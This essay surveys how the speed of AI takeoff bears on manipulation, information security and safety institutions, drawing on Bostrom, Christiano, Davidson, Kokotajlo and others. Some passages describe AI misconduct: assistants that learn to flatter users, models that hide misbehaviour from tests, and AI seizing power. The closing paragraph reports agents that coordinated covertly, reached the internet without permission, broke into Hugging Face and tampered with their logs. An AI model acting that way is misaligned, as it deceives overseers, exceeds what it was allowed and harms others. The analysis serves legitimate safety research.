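# How the speed of AI takeoff affects societal resilience and information security

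## What takeoff speed means and why it can cut both ways

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one lasting between a few hours and a few years.

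The length of takeoff affects how well people can cope with dangerous AI along the way. The most important dangers here are the manipulation of people, attacks on computer systems and on AI companies themselves, and the weakening of the institutions that do safety work. A slower takeoff is safer in that it gives everyone more time to prepare. But some harms accumulate with every month that a given AI system is in use, and a slower takeoff means more of those months.

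### Start date, capability and diffusion

Takeoff speed is how fast AI abilities grow once takeoff starts. People often confuse it with timelines, which are forecasts of when takeoff will start, and with the rate of diffusion, which is how fast those abilities spread from the companies that built them into wide use.

The phrase "slow takeoff" causes much of the confusion. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that people hear "slow" and conclude that powerful AI is far off, although many who use the word mean only that progress will be smooth. A smooth takeoff can be short, and it can start late. One commenter on the post imagines that superintelligence needs an enormous amount of computing and that the first AI able to transform the world needs about a third as much. Both would then be far off, but they might arrive only a year apart.

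The start date and speed of takeoff affect each other. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that if the difficulty of building human-level AI stays fixed, a faster takeoff starts later, because the earlier, weaker systems did less to speed up research.

Capability and diffusion more often move at different speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages. An ability first exists, probably inside one company. Then widely used products include it, and after that it measurably changes the economy or national security. American manufacturing adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist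 who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Davidson calls the growth of AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects "impact takeoff", and argues that either could be faster. Regulation might delay the impact of a very capable AI for decades, or it might suppress nearly all the economic effects until an AI system seizes power by force and the impact arrives all at once. The distinction matters here because a company's model is worth stealing from the day it exists, even if it is unreleased, whereas large-scale manipulation needs a product with many users or a tool that many people have.

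### Measuring the speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known categories of takeoff speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured takeoff from when a machine is roughly as able as a human to when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Bostrom chose these categories with human reactions in mind. He thought that in a slow takeoff, governments and other institutions could respond as it happened, and people could test each somewhat stronger system before the next one arrived.

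Much of the current debate is about what Bostrom would call moderate takeoffs. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for instance, has an 18-month takeoff when development runs at full speed. So "slow" now often means several years and "fast" several months, but people use these terms loosely enough that it is nearly always better to give a number.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Barnett notes a third possibility, that output never doubles within a year. Christiano expected slow takeoff but, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

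A "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with a recent world rate of about 3 percent. In the historical series that Davidson uses, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years and ended in 1977, and the latest took 19. Since 1913, each doubling has been less than twice as fast as the one before. Davidson cites one plausible case of a more than fourfold jump in speed, which the research group AI Impacts found around the invention of agriculture.

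A takeoff can count as slow by Christiano's test and still take nearly everyone by surprise. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully replace human labour and AI output triples every year. Human output is held constant at 81 units for simplicity, and AI output starts at 1 unit.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
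| 0 | 81 | 1 | 82 | |
| 1 | 81 | 3 | 84 | 2% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 90 | 7% |
| 3 | 81 | 27 | 108 | 20% |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 162 | 50% |
| 5 | 81 | 243 | 324 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make it a full doubling. Output then doubles in the fifth year alone. By Christiano's definition, this is a slow takeoff. Yet growth looks normal in the first year, and AI's share of the economy rises from a tenth at the end of the second year to three quarters at the end of the fifth. An agency that waited for clear economic evidence would have perhaps two years left.

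There are also reasons not to measure takeoff by economic output at all. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators, which may show little until long after dangerous abilities exist. Limited factories and equipment can also hold output down. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital. Yudkowsky objects that governments can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but an AI system able to do catastrophic harm does not need a permit. For security and manipulation, then, the useful measure is the time between levels of ability, with diffusion tracked separately.

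### Resilience and the things at risk

Whether a takeoff is too fast depends on what has to keep up with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm along a chain: someone develops an AI ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Laws and company policies can act on the first two links by changing what companies build or who can get it. Adaptation is everything people do about the later links, taking the AI and its spread as given.

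Society can reduce the harm from a dangerous use of AI at three points. Avoidance makes the use harder or more expensive. Defence is meant to stop the use from succeeding when it happens anyway. Remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

In their election example, someone uses AI to make fake recordings of a candidate, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters believe something false, such as the wrong polling date, or judge the candidates differently than they otherwise would. The wider impact is a result that does not reflect what voters want, and less trust in elections. To avoid such use, a government can make election interference a crime, and social media platforms can require proof that an account belongs to a human. Defences include public awareness campaigns, detection tools, and records attached to a genuine photo or video that show where it came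 from. The remedies are impartial investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote, which Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all held.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle: identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the suitable ones and measure whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. In this sense, societal resilience is a society's ability to avoid, withstand and repair harm from AI abilities that already exist. The adaptation lag is the time between the arrival of a dangerous ability and the defences, rules or habits that address it. It can be very long; societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, which would be worst where even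 a temporary failure does permanent damage.

They emphasise adaptation partly because AI abilities get cheaper. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. As the price falls, more groups can build a model of a given ability, and some will do it without safeguards. So although a long takeoff leaves more time to build defences, it also lets each ability reach more people who would misuse it.

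*Manipulation* means changing what people believe or do through methods they would reject if they saw them. For example, a chatbot that poses as a friend to shift someone's vote is manipulating them, whereas openly arguing for a tax is persuasion.

*Information security* is the protection of computers, data and AI models from theft, tampering and disruption. It covers hospitals and power grids as well as AI companies. AI companies also have to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A small team with the weights can often remove the model's safeguards cheaply. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs, which is called *distillation*.

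*Safety institutions* are the company teams, outside evaluators, government bodies and research groups that find and reduce AI risks. METR and Apollo Research are outside evaluators; the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies. Safety institutions have adaptation lags too. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review first published in January 2025, needed two interim updates that year because, as Sarma and colleagues note, AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report to keep up.

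### State hazard and step hazard

Speed affects the dangers in different ways, and the distinction between state risks and step risks, which Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence*, helps to sort them. A state risk comes from being in a particular state, so it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with asteroids. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from moving into a new state, and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

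Applied to AI, state hazard is danger that accumulates each month that AI of a given ability is in use. Step hazard is danger that comes with each increase in ability, however long the increase takes. For example, when a company trains a stronger model, nobody yet knows how it will behave. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) concludes that spreading the same progress over more months increases state hazard but does not change step hazard.

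A state hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.06 over six months and 0.36 over three years. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, where H is the accumulated hazard, so it is about 6 percent over six months and 30 percent over three years.

On these definitions alone, a slower takeoff seems to have only downsides, so any benefit has to come from how people use the extra months. They could learn more about each model before building the next, or put a defence in place. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats both as reasons to scale up a technology slowly, and adds that its harms may be harder to fix once it is widely used.

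Suppose AI systems start to imitate voices, and banks that identify callers by voice need 18 months from the first sighting to build a better check. If the imitations become good enough for theft after 36 months, the new check is ready 18 months early. But if they become good enough after 6 months, customers are exposed for 12 months.

A slower takeoff can do more damage when a harm has no defence. For example, as fakes improve, public figures can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. If this erodes trust in evidence by the same amount every month until the fakes are good enough for theft, it does six times as much damage over 36 months as over 6.

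Which case is worse depends on the relative size of the two harms. If theft does *a* damage per month and lost trust does *b*, the total damage is 12*a* + 6*b* in the short case and 36*b* in the long case, so the long case is worse whenever *b* is more than two fifths of *a*. If theft does more damage per month than lost trust, the best interval is exactly 18 months, just long enough to finish the defence. If lost trust does more damage, the shortest interval is best.

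In practice, the 18 months might shrink if AI helps to build the defence, or stretch if the banks ignore the first sighting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly compares the time between important changes in AI with the time needed to respond to them, and cautions that a response slower than the changes does not prove that protection is falling behind. Existing safeguards may already cover the new ability, or its developer may hold it back until they do. Still, most of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about whether the harms people can defend against, given enough time, outweigh the harms that grow the longer takeoff lasts.

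## The view that a slow takeoff gives manipulation more time

The harm from lost trust in genuine recordings grows for as long as takeoff lasts. Some writers on AI safety think the same is true of harm from manipulation in general. They expect AI systems to get good at changing people's minds well before those systems can plan and act on their own, and a slow takeoff lengthens the time in between. By the time the most dangerous systems arrive, the people who have to deal with them may be too confused or divided to do so.

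### When arguments become a security hole

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, imagined a program that takes any conclusion, including a moral one, and returns the arguments most likely to convince any given audience. Once such programs are common, whoever runs the best one could change the values of anyone who joins a discussion.

Listening to arguments normally helps people judge what is true, because it is easier to make a good case for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose a listener meets a convincing case for 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If a claim starts with an even chance of being true, a convincing case for it raises that chance to 75 percent. Now suppose an AI program supplies a convincing case for 95 percent of claims, whether true or false. A convincing case then leaves the chance at 50 percent, and a listener who still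 raises it to 75 percent is easily misled.

The safe response is to ignore arguments and look at who is making them. Benquo, whom Kokotajlo quotes alongside Dai, suggested that most people may already do this, dismissing high-flown reasoning and trusting signs of group membership that are hard to fake. That may be sensible for each person, but it is a poor way for a society to settle a new question, such as whether an AI model is safe to release.

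Dai could see only two defences that would work in the long run. One is for AI systems to filter out merely persuasive arguments, which would first require a way to tell them from correct ones, including in philosophy. The other is for people to communicate only with a circle of trusted humans and AIs.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Daniel Kokotajlo developed this worry into a scenario in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), while working with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He argues that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to reduce AI risk, which may be well before an AI takes over. If a society gets worse at noticing and solving problems, that date moves closer even if AI progresses at the same pace. People could lose the ability to steer the future before any powerful autonomous AI exists.

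Several of the tools he listed were already in use in weak form. Political campaigns test and target their messages, and recommendation algorithms choose much of the news people see. He expected millions of people to talk every day to chatbots that their owners could retrain to promote a government or an ideology. He also imagined a "coach" that reads everything known about a person and advises someone else on how to win that person over. More speculatively, he mentioned drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that make an AI system change sides. An attacker who steals a copy of an AI can experiment on it until one of these inputs works, so the theft of model weights could also lead to manipulation.

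Defences have improved along with persuasion tools, and Kokotajlo says it is unclear which has gained more so far. His main reason to expect the tools to improve faster than defences is that they benefit directly from progress in data and AI. Many persuasion strategies only work after a lot of refinement for a particular kind of person. A system that learns from millions of conversations can do this refinement, but no human persuader has enough time or conversations. Earlier propagandists had to rely on slow, noisy signs of success, whereas such a system can learn constantly, and language models make it easy to measure something as subtle as a user's ideology.

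There may also be what he calls an overhang, meaning available progress that nobody has yet made because it seems unethical or risky. As the price falls, someone eventually tries it, and richer imitators follow.

None of this requires human-level AI, or even very large gains. Kokotajlo thinks it would be a big deal if a group's messages spread at a 10 percent higher rate. If each reader passes a message on 10 percent more often, the tenth round of sharing reaches 2.6 times as many people and the twentieth reaches 6.7 times as many, until the message runs out of new readers. A small advantage therefore matters more when it has longer to compound.

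The most important scenario in the essay concerns ideologies, in a broad sense that includes religions and political movements:

1. Groups use the tools on outsiders to win converts, and on their own members to keep them loyal.
2. The groups with the most money and data build better tools, which improve further with use.
3. Those groups grow at the expense of others and split less often, because the tools standardise what members believe.
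4. The world ends up with fewer and stronger ideologies, less willing to compromise, just when it has to agree on what to do about AI.

Kokotajlo thinks it possible but unlikely that the side with the truth would win more often if every side had such tools, since two decades of widespread internet use do not seem to have had that effect. His evidence that public reasoning got worse over the previous decade is thin, and consists mostly of his own impression. A later essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, goes further and treats declining collective thinking as an existing condition that will help dependence on AI to develop. If that is right, some of the damage came before takeoff, so a fast takeoff would not avoid it.

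Kokotajlo is cautious about his conclusion. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually and do real but modest harm to public reasoning, though he does not rule out something far worse, "especially during a slow takeoff". He gives only a 5 percent chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He says that people who think a fast takeoff is less likely than he does should take more interest in persuasion tools.

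### Why the danger needs a slow takeoff

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, argues that friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do, but that personal attention is scarce. AI companions and assistants could supply it to everyone. They would take several years to spread and affect society, so the essay treats them as relevant only if takeoff is relatively slow.

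The essay describes three systems and estimates the chance that each becomes technically possible at least a year before AI can make long-term strategic plans. It assumes that, in addition to general progress in AI, someone spends about $100 million on each system.

| System | What it can do to about half the people who use it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After one conversation, they trust it above other sources for the next few days, although someone warned them that it might lie | 15% |
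| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They ask it for advice on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

The essay calls these numbers "very made-up", but its reasoning for the gap is stronger. Persuasion is much easier to train than running a company, because a conversation lasts minutes or hours and its result is soon clear, while a business plan takes months to succeed or fail. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions.

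A manipulative system can appear without anyone wanting one. If a company trains its assistant on customer ratings, the assistant may learn to tell people what they want to hear and to give them weak versions of opposing views. Defences against manipulation can also cause harm. Parents who fear that a rival's AI will manipulate their children may let them use only an AI that shares the family's beliefs, and if enough people do this, society splits into groups that can barely talk to each other. In that case, a longer takeoff would give people more time to build harmful defences.

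*Risks from AI persuasion* also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people fairly hard to manipulate, since anyone whom strangers could easily control would have lost out. The CIA's MKUltra programme had little success finding methods of mind control. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and studies of political persuasion available at the time mostly found small effects. According to the essay, past alarms about declining public reasoning were mostly wrong, and the persuasion threat is perhaps a tenth as large as the more standard danger of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

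### The safety community as a target

In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trevor (2023) argues that powerful organisations can already steer how people think, and that a slow takeoff gives them years to use this ability on AI safety researchers, whom he worries about more than the general public. His shorter follow-up, *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, makes the same case.

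A "clown attack" exploits people's concern for social status. If an idea's most visible supporters are people an audience looks down on, the audience will avoid the idea for fear of looking like them. They may never examine it, and may not notice why they avoid it. Someone who wanted to suppress an idea could try to arrange this. trevor treats the clown attack mainly as an example of what a systematic search for weaknesses in human thinking could find.

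His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Human minds have weaknesses that others can exploit without the victim noticing.
2. An organisation with data on the behaviour of millions of people, and control over what they see, can find these weaknesses by trial and error, even with fairly simple AI.
3. The largest technology companies and some intelligence agencies have the data and the control, and good reasons to use them secretly.
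4. A slow takeoff gives them longer to do it while the problem of controlling advanced AI remains unsolved.
5. Only a small community works on that problem, and these organisations could discredit it, divide it or bring it under their influence.

A slow takeoff would therefore endanger safety work directly, whatever the AI systems do. The AI safety community would be an especially likely target if it campaigned for a pause in AI development, because companies and governments depend on AI for profit and information warfare. In 2023, trevor estimated that about 300 people were working exclusively on AI alignment.

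### How well the premises hold up

It is hard to deny that people have exploitable weaknesses, but critics in the comments dispute how much an attacker gains from them. The post compares these weaknesses to "zero days", software flaws that attackers can use before anyone has fixed them. One critic replied that a zero day can give an attacker control of a whole computer, while the human equivalent is more like junk food, which might make someone eat 5 percent more. People have also always used low-status messengers to discredit ideas. Another commenter answered that religions, parties and nations already get people to act against their own interests without new technology, and that manipulation could become much more effective than it is today without reaching total control. Eventually trevor conceded that the weaknesses he had in mind are too "squishy and unreliable" for the comparison with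 zero days.

A weaker version of the premise is enough for the argument. One sympathetic commenter read trevor as describing small effects on each person that add up across a population and may decide whether a movement succeeds, as the effects of propaganda sometimes do.

Large-scale trial and error is a real advantage. The post relies on "multi-armed bandit" algorithms, which try several options, measure the results and gradually show people more of whatever is working. Testing whether a new version of a message raises the share of readers who respond from 1.0 to 1.1 percent takes about 160,000 readers per version by the usual statistical standards. Few psychology laboratories could recruit that many, but a large social media platform could run such tests routinely, without any theory of why the new version works.

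But the platform can only learn from what it can measure. It can measure clicks and reading time much better than what someone will believe next year, so its algorithm can become excellent at keeping people on a website without learning how to change their politics. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that even asking people for their opinions straight after a conversation gives a flawed signal, because they may not mean what they say and the change may not last.

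The post calls its claims about this new kind of psychological research "mathematically provable". When a reader asked for the proof, trevor said it was really a statistical induction: with enough data on behaviour in a controlled setting, an algorithm can steer people in any direction it can measure. This is a reasonable hypothesis about what is possible, but it doesn't establish how large the effects are. The follow-up post describes manipulation as becoming ten times more effective every four years, but gives no measurements to support the figure.

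The weakest premise is that powerful organisations are already doing this. The first post claims with more than 70 percent confidence that clown attacks are prevalent and that governments or intelligence agencies deliberately use them. Its best example is the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, which many people dismissed early on because of who was promoting it. One commenter agreed that someone had probably discredited the theory on purpose, but saw no evidence that such attacks were widespread or that AI companies were behind any of them. Others thought that views are mostly discredited by foolish supporters whom nobody recruited. Political movements, for instance, discredit their opponents by arguing with the silliest ones they can find.

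trevor agreed that most clowns are not part of an attack, and argued that this gives the real attackers cover. He also says that a world in which manipulation technology had won would look a lot like the present one, but admits that a world without it would too. If both are equally likely to produce what people see around them, then what they see is no evidence either way. The post tries to get around this by putting the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that minds are safe. That makes sense when deciding whether to take a cheap precaution, such as covering a webcam or spending less time on social media, both of which trevor recommends. It is no reason to believe that the attacks are happening.

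There is some evidence against this view. One critic noted that advertisers have enormous data and a strong profit motive, yet their targeting often misses. YouTube, for example, had not worked out that the critic was not a Christian. trevor replied that companies hold back because eerily accurate advertisements drove users away in the mid-2010s. That may be right, but it makes the theory compatible with both good and bad targeting, so neither can test it. Another critic asked why a left-leaning Silicon Valley had failed to prevent Donald Trump's election in 2016 if it could steer opinion so well. The same critic observed that when Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter exposed the company's workings, the fight was mostly about how strictly to moderate the left and the right, which is a crude way to influence people.

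The AI safety community is small, and scandals or outsiders can damage its reputation without help from an intelligence agency. When trevor estimated about a 30 percent chance that attacks would seriously damage AI safety by 2033, he pointed to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety work, and to the 2023 crisis over OpenAI's leadership. Neither resulted from a covert campaign. More recently, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described an attack by someone motivated by writings about AI doom. People in AI safety condemned the attack, while some opponents of AI celebrated it.

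The trend by 2023 was also better than the theory would suggest. The heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and one commenter noted that the press had mostly stopped treating the idea as science fiction. trevor admitted that safety organisations had several times done better than he expected. He also agreed with a reader who warned that people might avoid thinking about AI safety if they associate it with paranoia, so spreading his theory carelessly might help the attackers.

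### What a slower takeoff would change

Suppose the safety community faces a constant risk of serious damage. If the chance of damage is 30 percent over ten years, it is about 3.5 percent a year and only about 7 percent over two years. A risk that accumulates with time in this way is a state hazard, and it is the simplest argument for preferring a short takeoff.

The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same and that nobody learns to resist. Yet trevor himself writes that the clown attack works on people until they discover it, and Kokotajlo says that defences against older propaganda improved partly because people grew wise to it. A long takeoff gives people time to learn too. They may also get some warning, since the critic who brought up the 2016 election expected manipulation tools to affect the general public more strongly than the specialists who make decisions about AI,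 and so would expect the world to go visibly mad before the specialists did. But a system that keeps testing new methods may find them faster than people can learn to recognise them.

Another problem with blaming slow takeoff is that a fast one can give manipulators more time. By trevor's account, the manipulation began in the 2010s, long before AI reached roughly human-level ability, so the length of exposure depends on when takeoff ends. A five-year takeoff that starts in 2028 ends in 2033. A six-month takeoff that starts in 2036 is ten times as fast, but gives manipulators about three more years. This matters in practice because, as Davidson points out, a faster takeoff tends to start later if human-level AI is equally hard to build. trevor blurs the distinction between takeoff and the years before it by suggesting that slow takeoff may already be happening, depending on the definition.

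The argument still holds in a conditional form. If tools for changing minds improve faster than people's defences for years before AI can plan and act alone, a longer takeoff will leave society and the safety community less able to deal with what comes next. This doesn't depend on anyone running secret experiments on AI researchers. One of trevor's critics thought he was looking for exotic new techniques when old ones would be enough, because demagogues and cult leaders already know how to win followers, and a chatbot could give each follower the individual attention that a demagogue cannot. Companies competing for users might produce a similar result unintentionally.

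Even if a slow takeoff gives manipulation more time, it is not necessarily worse overall, because the extra years may be worth having to build other defences. A fast takeoff that produced an AI with bad goals and superhuman social skills would still pose a danger of manipulation, and people would have less time to notice it.

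## The view that a fast takeoff outruns society's defences

The main worry about a fast takeoff is that it leaves people too little time to respond. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior figures at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

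An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff caused by AI systems doing AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all of this research and nothing else held it back, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They call this uncertain, and add that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society longer to respond.

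Rapid progress would bring forward dangers such as AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks, but it would not bring forward every defence by the same amount. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. The problem could be worse if models that are good at biology appear before safeguards that stop terrorists from using them.

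Computer security is a partial exception. Attack and defence in this field are both mostly digital, so Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack, although the organisations under attack may still be slow to act.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025) imagine that all the discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 took place in the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would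 have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would run the same course in less time. But AI can speed up research far more than human learning, discussion, or institutions with fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology takes its usual century to develop but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would probably make more serious mistakes.

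If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, an American president's four-year term would cover forty years' worth of change. Governments that took five years to negotiate a treaty would see fifty years' worth of change before they finished. A court that took two years to decide a case would be ruling on technology twenty years out of date.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments take a long time, as in drug development. This could be bad for defence, because AI might become expert at finding software flaws well before it can shorten a drug trial.

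Faster change may also be harder to adjust to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese exports, which some economists think hurt workers more because it happened so quickly. People who lose their jobs need time to retrain, and a government dealing with mass unemployment has less attention for other dangers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that faster progress would make good decisions harder. They do not claim that it would be worse overall, since it would also bring medical advances and greater wealth sooner. The decade they imagine is longer than many takeoffs that people now call slow. If they are right, even a fairly slow takeoff would put institutions under great strain, and a faster one would add to it.

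### Adaptation lag and the spread of dangerous abilities

The adaptation lag includes the time it takes to notice a danger, choose a response, develop it and get it to the people who need it. AI may greatly speed up development but do little to speed up the other steps.

Suppose that a new kind of attack takes 20 months of research, while the defence takes 10 months of research and then 10 months of approval, manufacturing and distribution. If work on both starts at the same time, the defence is ready just in time. If AI makes all research ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the attack is ready after 2 months and the defence after 11, so people have no protection for 9 months. Both sides have equally good AI, but the attacker gains more from it because the attack requires only research.

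Defensive AI can keep up if the defence is nearly all research. If the defence in the example needed 20 months of research and no distribution, it would still be ready at the same time as the attack. Defenders could even gain an advantage. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of forecasting in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). If AI becomes good at predicting how and when terrorists will attack before it can help them make weapons, speeding up AI research makes people safer.

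However, they think safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research, because its results are harder to measure. If a model stops misbehaving in tests, it may have improved, or it may have learned to hide the misbehaviour. Automated researchers make the fastest progress on problems with a clear score, which safety problems often lack.

Preparation can shorten the slow steps. Suppose the government in the example settles the approval rules and builds the factories beforehand. If this cuts the final stage from 10 months to 2, the period without protection falls from 9 months to 1. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. These efforts include screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning for AI-assisted cyberattacks and teaching people to recognise misleading media.

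The time available to prepare also depends on capability proliferation, the spread of a dangerous ability to more people and groups. The lack of a defence may do little harm while only one careful company has the ability, but once anyone can download it, someone will probably misuse it. On the podcast Cognitive Revolution, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the time between an ability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If the adaptation lag is longer than this buffer, the ability reaches potential attackers before the defence is ready.

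Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Bernardi and colleagues likewise think that controlling which AI systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

A fast takeoff could shorten the buffer society has for building defences. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. At that rate, the requirement falls to a tenth in 15 months. If software improved ten times as fast, this would take six or seven weeks, and a defence that takes a year to build would arrive far too late.

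This view assumes that other developers learn the same methods. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have strong reasons to keep its methods secret, and if it succeeded, few outsiders could misuse its most powerful AI. The company would also be much further ahead of everyone else.

### Small leads that become decisive

When progress accelerates, a lead of a few months becomes increasingly valuable. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and the efficiency of their software doubles every 4.5 months. The leader's software is then always about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's.

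In the model that Chan and colleagues use for an intelligence explosion, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the leader completes nine doublings in about 17 months. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader's software is now about 15 times as efficient as the follower's. The calculation leaves out limits on computing and data, which might slow the leader, and the possibility that the follower copies the leader's work.

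A lead of this size would weaken the checks that companies, states and branches of government place on each other. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyber operations. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Someone with secret access to the best AI could also use it to persuade key decision-makers, without needing a mass audience or years to build a following. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that people who briefly gain power during rapid change could use it to take over institutions and stay in power.

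The spread of AI can limit such leads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Faster copying would help those behind catch up, but it would also shorten the adaptation buffer. Better defences are a less risky way to preserve the balance, since a country that can protect itself has less reason to fear a rival's lead.

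### Who works on alignment

Alignment may also get less attention in a fast takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) argues that a slow takeoff would expose many alignment problems early, in ordinary products. Companies would then work on them for commercial reasons. For example, a company would want to fix an assistant that lies about having finished a job, even if the company wasn't worried about human extinction.

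In a fast takeoff, by contrast, the danger that AI will seize power never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so most alignment research would come from the few people who were already worried. A slow takeoff could produce many more alignment researchers. By trevor's estimate, about 300 people worked only on alignment in 2023. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and reassigning a few hundred of them would double the 2023 total.

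Shlegeris gives the example of using AI systems to help people evaluate another system's answers. Another example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He had once thought only alignment researchers would pursue these ideas, but came to believe that ordinary engineers would try simple versions of them anyway. He was less sure that the engineers would develop the methods as far as safety requires. On this view, people preparing for a slow takeoff should try to predict which problems companies will neglect, and work on those.

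The argument assumes that problems in weaker systems resemble the ones that will matter later, and that companies fix the causes of the problems they find. If a company penalises a model whenever it catches the model cheating, it may end up with a model that cheats only when nobody can tell. A slow takeoff would give researchers more chances to discover this, but commercial pressure might not push them to look, because customers don't complain about faults they haven't noticed.

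Some alignment problems have shown up early. Current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In the most serious case that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

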